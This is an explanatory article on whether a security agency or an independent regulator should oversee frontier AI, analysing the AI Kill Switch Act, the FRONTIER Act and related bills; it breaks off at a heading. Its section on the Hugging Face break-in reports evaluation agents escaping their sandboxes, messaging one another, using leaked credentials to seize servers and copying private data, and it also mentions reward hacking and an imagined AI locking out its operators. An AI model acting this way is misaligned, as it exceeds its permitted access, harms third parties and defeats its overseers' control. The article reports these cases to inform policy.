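# Who should regulate frontier AI: a security agency or an independent multidisciplinary regulator

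## The question and the powers involved

The regulation of frontier AI is the use of law to control the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the companies that build them. Much of the public argument concerns what the rules should be, such as whether a developer should need a licence before releasing a model. A government that wants rules must also choose who will have the power to decide which models the law covers, write the detailed requirements, obtain evidence that companies would rather keep private, and order a dangerous system stopped.

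One candidate is a security agency, a body whose main mission is defence, intelligence or homeland security and which the head of government controls directly. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security is the security agency that a bill proposes for the role. Another candidate is an independent regulator with staff from computer science, security, law, economics, health and civil rights. Other designs lie in between, such as a new office inside a commerce ministry. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that American lawmakers have called for AI "kill switches" while leaving it dangerously unclear who would pull them, what they would shut off and on what grounds.

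### Where the frontier begins

A model that was at the "frontier" two years ago may be unremarkable now, so drafters of statutes have mostly defined the term with a number. They usually choose training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal set the threshold at 10^26 operations in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, started from the same figure, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would instead cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and it adds a revenue test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch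 Bill* (2026).

A threshold based on compute lets legal duties begin early, because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold gradually stops matching the models that worry people. Testing models for dangerous abilities addresses the concern more directly, but it requires someone with the authority to demand the tests.

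### The four powers

Compulsory process is the legal power to force people or companies to provide testimony, documents or access. For instance, when staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission suspect insider trading, they can subpoena a broker's records to see who bought the shares and when. An agency can issue this kind of demand, called an administrative subpoena, without a judge's prior approval, and normally goes to court only if the recipient refuses to comply.

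Frontier AI companies hold nearly all the evidence about their models, including the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), safety test results, and logs of what the model did while staff were using it. Bills differ on how an outsider would get access to it. Hawley and Blumenthal would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers instead.

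Definitional power is the authority to decide, by rule or by designation, which companies, systems or events a law covers. The Commerce Department used such a power on November 23, 2026, when it added the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and six other firms to its Entity List, a register of foreign companies that face special export restrictions (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

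How a statute defines harm and risk largely determines when a regulator can act. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, outlined in ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The state laws of California and New York count deaths or damage as a catastrophic risk only if they arise from a single incident. The federal draft had no such limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so harm that built up over many small incidents could have qualified. Developers would also have had to report some near misses, because the draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" did not require actual harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated a narrower draft bill that would let the government block a model only over biological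 weapons, cyberattacks or escape from the developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud.

The proposals also differ on who could later change which systems are covered. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official raise the thresholds by rule. Requiring congressional approval stops an agency from expanding its own jurisdiction, but it also means the definition can change only as fast as Congress acts, while the models change every few months.

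Rulemaking is the process by which an agency issues binding rules under powers granted by statute. In the United States, the agency usually publishes a proposal and takes public comments first. An interim rule, however, can take effect before the agency has dealt with comments. Commerce issued one on November 16, 2026, aimed at Chinese AI developers who were renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Legislatures delegate rulemaking because they cannot foresee the details, and in AI the details can determine most of the policy. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would allow a testing centre within Commerce to limit how fast a company's models may grow in capability. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could use this power to in effect ban fully automated AI research.

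An emergency order is a binding instruction to restrict or stop something at once, before a full hearing. In September 2026, California regulators closed Nano Banc of Irvine and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in charge of it, ABA Banking Journal reported. Another bank agreed to take on substantially all the deposits. A hospital or software firm that runs on a suspended AI model may have no such arrangement, which would make a mistaken order more harmful. Some drafters would therefore keep this power away from agencies. Under Anthropic's draft bill, Commerce could ask for a halt but only a federal judge could order one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

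These powers depend on one another. An agency that can halt a model but cannot compel evidence has to act on whatever the developer chooses to disclose. With only the power to compel evidence, it could warn of a danger but not stop it. A body that can expand what the law covers also expands the reach of its subpoenas and stop orders. A legislature can divide the powers among several bodies, so the question of who should regulate may have more than one answer.

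### Independence and breadth are different things

A regulator is independent to the extent that the law protects it from day-to-day political direction. The law usually does this through fixed terms, limits on dismissal, several members instead of a single head, and funding that politicians cannot easily cut. A regulator is multidisciplinary if its mandate and staff span several fields. Advocates often ask for both qualities together, but a regulator can have either without the other.

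The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, is broad but not independent. Its leaders are the heads of national intelligence, consumer protection and federal personnel and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and they must consult religious organisations and public interest groups, among others. But the president created the group and chose its leaders. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, by contrast, sets interest rates without direction from ministers, but most of its members are economists.

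Breadth and independence also address different problems. Breadth makes a regulator less likely to overlook risks. Cybersecurity specialists will probably recognise a model that can write malware, but may not recognise one that can help a novice grow a pathogen. Independence protects a regulator from political pressure. If Homeland Security hired biologists, a president could still tell the department what to conclude, and a board of engineers with ten-year terms would still lack expertise in biology.

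Both come in degrees, and a regulator's legal independence can differ from its independence in practice. Congress set up the Federal Trade Commission as an independent body, but its chairman now helps lead the president's task force.

### The American bodies

A handful of US institutions come up again and again in this debate.

- The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the cabinet department for border security, counter-terrorism, disaster response and the protection of civilian infrastructure.
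- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the military's agency for intercepting foreign communications, breaking codes and protecting sensitive government systems.
- The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies and advises the president.
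- The Department of Commerce promotes American business and also runs most export controls.
- CAISI, the department's centre for testing AI models, began as the AI Safety Institute and has had the official abbreviation CAISSI since autumn 2026. Congress had never formally authorised it, as FedScoop noted in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the securities markets.
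- The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation: brokers fund it, and it sets and enforces rules for them under the SEC's supervision.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law across most of the economy.

### The position in December 2026

No federal statute creates a frontier AI regulator, and American policy has shifted considerably on whether there should be one. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for the licensing of powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The federal government later began opposing states' attempts to regulate AI. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped their developers' control in several incidents. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll from that September in which six in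 ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

Several rival bills are now pending, and Hashim and colleagues count three as serious: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would also require approval before each release. The Kill Switch Act would give shutdown powers to Homeland Security, and Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy. Mother Jones also mentions proposals for a new cabinet-level AI department. Each of these plans puts the powers in a cabinet department, whose head the president can dismiss at will. None would create a fully independent commission, the design that people most often contrast with a security agency.

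Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with a Republican still in the White House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in AI legislation in both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Meanwhile, the administration relies on a voluntary accord that six companies signed on September 29 and that creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

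The US government already has power over frontier AI, even without a dedicated regulator. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of its newest models. Because the company could not check nationality at scale, the models became unavailable to everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argued that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Without a designated regulator, officials improvise with laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

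### Four tests

A design for a regulator has to pass four tests, and most disputes over the choice come down to how much weight each deserves.

Expertise is the ability to hire and keep people who understand both the models and the harms they could cause. These are separate skills, and AI companies also compete for people who understand the models.

Speed means the time between learning of a danger and acting on it, not the time a new regulator needs to start work. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

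A regulator is accountable if courts, Congress or the public can find out what it did, make it give reasons, and get a bad decision reversed. Secrecy is the main obstacle to this. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing how a model could help build a weapon is dangerous.

Resistance to abuse or capture is how well a regulator withstands attempts to misuse it. A captured regulator bends its decisions towards the interests of the companies it regulates or the politicians above it. The Megaspeed case has raised suspicions of capture. According to reporting that Lau and colleagues cite, Commerce agents had spent months investigating the company over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. House Democrats are now looking into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced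 his decisions. The department says it followed proper procedure. Officials could also abuse a regulator's powers by using a stop order to punish a company that has displeased the government.

The tests conflict with one another. Holding a hearing before every order makes the regulator more accountable but slower. The people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for the companies that build them, or hope to, so relying on their expertise brings a risk of capture. Fixed terms protect a commissioner from improper instructions from the president, but also from proper ones that voters asked for. Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe within weeks will put speed first, while someone who mainly fears government control of every advanced model will accept some delay in return for review by a judge.

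### The kinds of evidence

Bills specify exactly which powers a body would get, but nobody has used those powers yet, and drafters revise the bills quickly. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding certain safety duties. Broadband Breakfast reported that by November 19 Trahan was proposing to keep the more protective state laws.

Theories of bureaucracy predict how agencies behave under different kinds of control, and statistical studies test some of those predictions across many agencies. But legislatures do not choose at random which agencies to make independent, so an independent agency may perform well because of the kind of work it was given rather than because of its independence. Court decisions settle which designs the US Constitution permits, but they do not establish whether those designs are good.

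Historical cases, such as the dispute over civilian control of nuclear energy after the Second World War, have known outcomes, but they are few, and an advocate can usually find one that supports their position. The records of existing agencies are more directly relevant because they show how particular departments have behaved when they had subpoena or rulemaking powers, although the work was different and the leaders have often changed since. Only the events of 2026 involve frontier AI itself. They cover a few months, a few companies and a single administration, so it is hard to separate the effects of the agencies' structure from the choices of the people running them.

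## What the AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security define who is covered, write the rules, issue subpoenas and order a model shut down. That makes it the clearest American proposal for regulation by a security agency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026 as H.R. 9917. It would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which created the department. The bill gives nearly every power to the Secretary "acting through the Director" of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), so the CISA director would exercise those powers on the Secretary's behalf.

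Lieu's office published the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as a 15-page draft dated July 13. The House's official record lists the bill introduced ten days later under the same long title. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a legislation tracker's summary of the numbered bill, gives the same thresholds, deadlines and fines. The main provisions therefore appear unchanged. Some wording may have changed, so arguments that depend on a single phrase apply to the draft and may not apply to the introduced bill.

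### Which companies and models the law would cover

The bill's duties fall on a "covered entity" that runs a "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. An entity is covered if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the technology to outsiders through a hosted service or programming interface, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A large software firm that builds another company's model into its products could qualify without training a model itself. The revenue condition would exclude a start-up with a very capable model but few customers.

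The amount of computing needed to reach a threshold set in dollars depends on market prices. Suppose renting one AI chip costs $4 an hour. A model that took 30 million chip-hours to train would cost $120 million, which is above the $100 million threshold. If the price fell to $2 and the Secretary applied the new price, the same training would cost $60 million and the law would no longer cover the model. The draft leaves the Secretary to determine the prevailing price.

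Both dollar figures could change, because the Secretary would have to update the two definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover firms whose work could advance AI in national security (including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons), what the models can do, how developers release them, and any other factor the Secretary finds relevant. The draft doesn't limit how far the thresholds can move, so a Secretary could halve the revenue test one year and drop it the next. The Secretary could not change only the exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use. Yearly updates would keep the thresholds current, but a company could not tell from the statute whether the law would apply to it in two years.

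The July 13 draft defines a "covered incident" in the statute, so only Congress could change the definition, and the Secretary can issue an emergency order only after such an incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that CISA would also decide which security incidents count, but the draft does not give it that power.

### What companies would have to build and report

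By the same 90-day deadline, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring companies to keep the ability to stop inference (running a model to produce answers or actions), cut off users, and shut the whole system down. Companies would also need to be able to suspend any "account, user, or use pattern" that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky. The risk can be a covered incident, a violation of any law, or a violation of the company's own terms of service.

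This last requirement extends well beyond rogue models. The draft does not define a "use pattern", which could mean repeated attempts to write malware or everyone who asks about a certain subject. Ordinarily, the Secretary would have no express power to demand a suspension, because the clause only requires companies to be able to carry one out. But the emergency-order clause refers to the same list of actions. The Secretary could therefore name particular users in an order after an incident, provided the order was proportionate to it, and the draft gives those users no appeal.

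The draft also requires the Secretary to consider a graduated framework, but not to adopt one. Its milder steps include slowing a model down, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so the guidance could arrive three months after the binding rule.

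Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary could also put witnesses under oath, subpoena testimony and documents, and investigate inside the United States and, where other law permits, abroad. The draft does not limit subpoenas to covered companies, so a customer, a cloud provider or a former employee could receive one.

The power to inspect is much narrower. The draft provides for audits and on-site inspections only to check that a company has carried out an emergency order. The department could not test a model before release, and the draft does not expressly require companies to rehearse a shutdown. Most of what the department knew about a model would come from the developer's reports or from documents it had requested.

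The draft exempts non-public material that covered companies submit from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and from state, local and tribal equivalents. The exemption keeps dangerous details and trade secrets private, and companies may report more candidly if competitors cannot read what they submit. But it has no time limit and no public-interest test. The department could still choose to publish the material, but nobody could use these laws to force it to. Congress would receive a report after each emergency order, identifying the company and setting out the Secretary's determination and the actions ordered. The draft does not require a public version of that report, or any report to Congress about incidents that led to no order.

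### One emergency order, day by day

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and then determine that a covered incident has occurred; a credible threat is not enough. But no judge has to approve the order, and the company gets no hearing beforehand.

Suppose several power companies use an AI agent that starts ignoring its operators' instructions. At noon on Monday, March 1, 2027, the Secretary orders the developer to shut it down.

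| Latest date | Step | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 (day 0) | The Secretary issues the order. As soon as practicable, the developer preserves the model's weights and operating records, warns users where it can, and confirms that it has complied. | In force |
| March 3 (48 hours) | The developer may petition the Secretary to reconsider. | Stays in force |
| March 8 (five days after the petition) | The Secretary answers. If no answer comes, the law treats the petition as refused. | In force unless the Secretary relents |
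| April 30 (60 days after the order) | The developer may petition the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. | In force unless the Secretary or the court lifts it |

The Secretary who issued the order also decides the petition. Reconsideration may catch a factual mistake, such as the wrong model or a misread log, but it offers little protection against a Secretary with a bad motive, who can refuse by not replying and doesn't have to give reasons.

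The main check on the Secretary's order is the court. Nothing in the draft makes a developer wait for the Secretary's answer before appealing, so the developer could file on the first day and ask for a stay, which federal appeals courts can ordinarily grant while they review an agency's order. Without a stay, the shutdown could last for months. The draft sets no deadline for the court's decision and no date on which an order expires. Only the developer could appeal. The power companies would get a warning where practicable, but they would have no say under these provisions, even if losing the agent hurt them more than its faults did.

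If the developer kept the agent running for seven days in defiance of the order, the maximum penalty would be $140 million, at $20 million a day. For a company that only just met the revenue test, that is 28% of a year's revenue from the technology, and the maximum penalty for 25 days would equal the full year's revenue. Other violations carry up to $2 million a day, or $14 million for the same week. The Secretary could issue the order without first holding a hearing, but could impose either fine only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for one, and would have to weigh the company's culpability and good faith.

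Fining a developer that refused outright would not stop its model. The Secretary would have to refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a district court for an injunction, so a judge would become involved after all. The draft also disregards a violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A developer that tried to comply but whose kill switch failed might therefore owe nothing if it repaired the switch within that time.

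### Whether it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, cites two incidents that the bill is meant to address. The more dramatic is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened when the company used ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal server. They found flaws in that server and used it to reach the internet and to leave messages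 for one another. They then looked for the answers outside the sandboxes.

On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Over the next two days the agents exploited previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's machines and gained high-level control of several clusters. An internal research model did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI discovered the connection on July 20, after a security alert the day before, and disclosed its role on July 21.

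The draft bill is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and a week before OpenAI itself understood what had happened. Press accounts usually treat the bill as a response to the incident. The break-in drew political attention to the bill but cannot have shaped that text, which may explain why the bill fits the incident so badly.

Several of the draft's triggers clearly do not apply. Unintended conduct by a model becomes a covered incident if it causes deaths or a loss of $100 million, and neither company reported either. But a "loss-of-control scenario" requires no minimum harm, only that a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Agents that attack another company to cheat on a test easily fit that description.

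However, the draft excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role in the break-in, it described the incident as part of an internal evaluation. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* concludes that the incident would "probably not" have triggered the bill, and Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, reads the text the same way. The department could argue that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's live servers were not part of one. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that "other structured testing" carries no such condition and that the evaluation was still running. The wording probably favors OpenAI, but it would be odd to call a break-in at another firm a structured test, and a court would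 have to decide. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) avoids the problem by listing loss of control as an incident with no general exception for testing.

It is unclear whether the bill would cover the research model. Broadband Breakfast points out that OpenAI had not released it and that the bill concerns systems offered to third parties. But the draft puts that condition in its definition of the company, not of the technology. If OpenAI qualifies through its commercial models, a research prototype that cost enough to train could also be covered. If the tests were instead applied to each model separately, every new commercial model would be exempt until the calendar year after it had earned $500 million, which the sponsors are very unlikely to want. The Secretary could settle the question by rule.

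The bill might have been more useful before the break-in. During training runs in May and June, agents reached the internet and started leaving each other messages. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. Training is not obviously "structured testing". If the team's observation had counted as the company becoming aware of an incident, the 15-day report would have been due by mid-June, several weeks before the break-in. But CISA might not have seen the problem's importance, since the managers who handled it at OpenAI in early July did not.

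The other incident Lieu's office cites is the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic's models in June. According to Roll Call, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on one model, Fable 5. A weakness in safeguards is not a covered incident under the draft, so the Secretary probably could not have issued an order until the model had caused serious harm or slipped out of control.

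In other situations the same definitions are very broad. OpenAI says that current frontier models still engage in reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way to get a better score. Under a literal reading of the definitions, a commercial coding agent that cheats on a customer's task is pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The cheating would therefore be a reportable incident and a legal basis for an emergency order, though the proportionality requirement would limit what the Secretary could order.

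### The case for the bill

The sponsors' strongest argument is that developers should be required to have a way to shut down their own systems. As Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says in the statement from Lieu's office, no federal law guarantees that a developer can shut down its most powerful system. The same statement cites polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network adds that customers will trust developers who can stop their agents, which would let the industry move faster. These arguments don't depend on who orders a shutdown, so Congress could require a working off switch without giving Homeland Security a role.

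The sponsors' main argument for giving the department this power is clarity. They say that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic, and that a statute with named officials, defined triggers and an appeal would be better than improvisation. That is a fair criticism of what happened in June. But the draft does not restrict the export laws or any other existing power. A president who found the new triggers inconvenient could still use those powers, so the government would gain another power without its authority becoming clearer.

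The usual reason for choosing a security agency is speed. Under the bill, the Secretary can act without a hearing, and a petition does not suspend the order. But in the Hugging Face case, identifying the source of the attack was slow. The agents had control of several clusters by July 12, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own models until July 20. Until then, even a Secretary with complete legal authority would not have known whom to send an order to. OpenAI later concluded that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the bill does not require such monitoring.

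Supporters also stress the bill's restraint. Orders must be proportionate, and the graduated framework offers steps short of a shutdown. The Secretary must consult two other senior officials, as Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports, but neither can veto an order. All three serve at the president's pleasure, so consulting the other two adds knowledge of industry and foreign threats but no independence. No official responsible for health, energy or civil rights has a formal role, although a shutdown could affect hospitals and power grids, and suspending users could affect speech.

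### Objections and replies

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to stop an intrusion as it happened, and says that a mandated kill switch over a communications technology is extraordinarily dangerous if abused. The article cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because of worries about free speech and a single point of failure. The sponsors can reply that their bill covers only a few very large systems, requires an incident first, and allows an appeal to a court. That reply is reasonable for a model that has escaped its operators, but much weaker for the power to suspend users and use patterns, because the grounds for suspension include breaches of a company's terms of service. The sponsors could address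 the speech objection by deleting those grounds, without weakening the response to a rogue model.

Thierer also predicts a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the rule requires and then stop competing to be safer. Rules can have that effect, but this bill is a poor example because the rule would require an off switch and incident reports, not certify any model as safe. A developer could hardly advertise compliance as proof that its product was harmless.

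The bill would also give attackers a reason to go after shutdown controls, especially if the annual rules made those controls similar across companies. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the switch to an encryption chip that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in that access a year later. The comparison overstates what the bill requires, because the developer would carry out each order itself and Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers, as Anadolu explains. Companies that host their own models can already turn them off, and Anthropic did so for all its users in June.

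A model might also take over the shutdown controls before anyone uses them. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its operators out. The essay presents this as science fiction and calls instead for rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. The scenario is less fanciful than it was, because in July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. But this risk is more a reason to put the switch on separate systems and test it regularly than a reason not to have one. The Secretary could at least recommend such designs in the voluntary standards.

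CyberScoop also objects that CISA would have far too much discretion, and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is. Both objections have merit, but fixing one problem makes the other worse, because a regulator can avoid crude measures only by judging each model's capabilities, which takes discretion. The bill could ease this conflict by letting CISA add models based on published tests while Congress kept control of the revenue threshold.

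The last group of objections concerns other countries. Thierer notes that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so the burden would fall on American developers. But the draft does not mention nationality, and a foreign firm with enough revenue from a hosted model could meet its definitions, although enforcing an order abroad would be hard. Models that anyone can download are a bigger gap, because no company can shut down copies running on other people's machines. CyberScoop also warns that foreign governments will avoid American AI agents if Washington can turn them off. They are already worried. Politico cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch" after the White House's abrupt restrictions on new models. A statute with defined triggers might reassure them a little, but only if it replaced the White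 House's improvised powers.

### Prospects in the lame-duck session

By late October the bill had twelve cosponsors, including only two Republicans, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu has called for passage this year since at least August, when he argued in an interview that hacks by rogue agents had made it urgent (CNBC, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on November 18. According to Broadband Breakfast, he believes Congress can pass the bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress on January 3.

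The bill looks unlikely to become law before January. Both chambers would have to pass it in about four weeks, and the president would then have to sign it. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring single out chip export restrictions as the AI measure that Congress may take up before January. If the bill does not become law by then, it lapses and Lieu will have to reintroduce it.

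He would do so in a friendlier House. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities are enough to move a bill through committee but well short of the two-thirds needed in both chambers to override a veto. The Kill Switch Act's main omission is testing before release. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure.

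## Proposals for a civilian or independent regulator

Most of the alternatives to Homeland Security start with routine examination of models before anything goes wrong. They differ on who should examine the models, who should pay, and how much control the president should have over the regulator.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, the same day as the Kill Switch Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the pair's June draft would have given oversight to CAISI, with $300 million over three years. The bill instead creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The only funding it provides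 for the office is a fee that covers the cost of registering large developers.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, sorts developers into three tiers in a text dated the day before its introduction. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending must hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

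The Under Secretary could only raise these thresholds, whereas the Kill Switch Act's yearly updates could go in either direction. This limit would prevent the Under Secretary from extending the law to a start-up because it had displeased the White House. But it would also prevent the Under Secretary from lowering the thresholds as technology improved. If better training methods let a company reproduce today's most dangerous abilities with 5 × 10^25 operations, the model would fall outside the law until Congress amended it. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to take gains in efficiency into account, which is odd because such gains are usually a reason to lower a threshold.

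The rulemaking power is also narrow. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of rules, after public notice and comment. They would cover the minimum contents of safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and how large a change to a model or framework must be before it triggers new duties.

The Under Secretary would have no subpoena power and would learn about models mainly from reports that companies must submit. A developer would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under the Kill Switch Act. Large developers would also have to summarise, normally every three months, the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries would help with cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which was carried out mostly by an unreleased model.

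The government would depend on the verifiers for deeper access. A verifier could demand unredacted records from a very large developer, question its staff and inspect its systems. It would send the government an assessment at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could ask for the supporting material and order an extra assessment at any time. A subpoena could also go to a former employee or a cloud provider.

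### Whether private verifiers can be independent

A verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model might, for example, speed up drug discovery but make an engineered outbreak slightly more likely. Weighing those effects requires expertise beyond computer science. The bill gives the first judgment to a private organisation that the developer hires.

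Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, argues that technology moves too fast for fixed rules. Competing verifiers could keep improving their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work failed in practice. But competition could also make verifiers lenient, because developers have reason to pick the least demanding one and verifiers that want repeat business have reason to lower their standards.

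The bill tries to prevent this kind of capture by making each verifier demonstrate its independence from the industry. The Under Secretary must also revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. However, the bill gives verifiers immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless victims can prove wilful misconduct. Losing the licence would therefore be almost the only penalty for careless work, so verifiers would be less accountable than Fathom's description suggests.

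The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also worry about companies policing themselves, and their bill would use government evaluators. Their outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), includes civil penalties, an emergency power over dangerous models and room for stricter state laws. Government evaluators would not need to please a client, but the Commerce Department would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

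Private verification would also be slow to start. If the FRONTIER Act became law on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first verifier got its licence at the end of 2027, the largest developers would not have to hire one until the end of 2028, and the first assessment might not arrive until mid-2029. The methods may not be ready even then. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, warns that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act lets each verifier propose its own methods, but the Under Secretary would have to find every element of a verifier's plan adequate before granting a licence, which is hard without an accepted standard.

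### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

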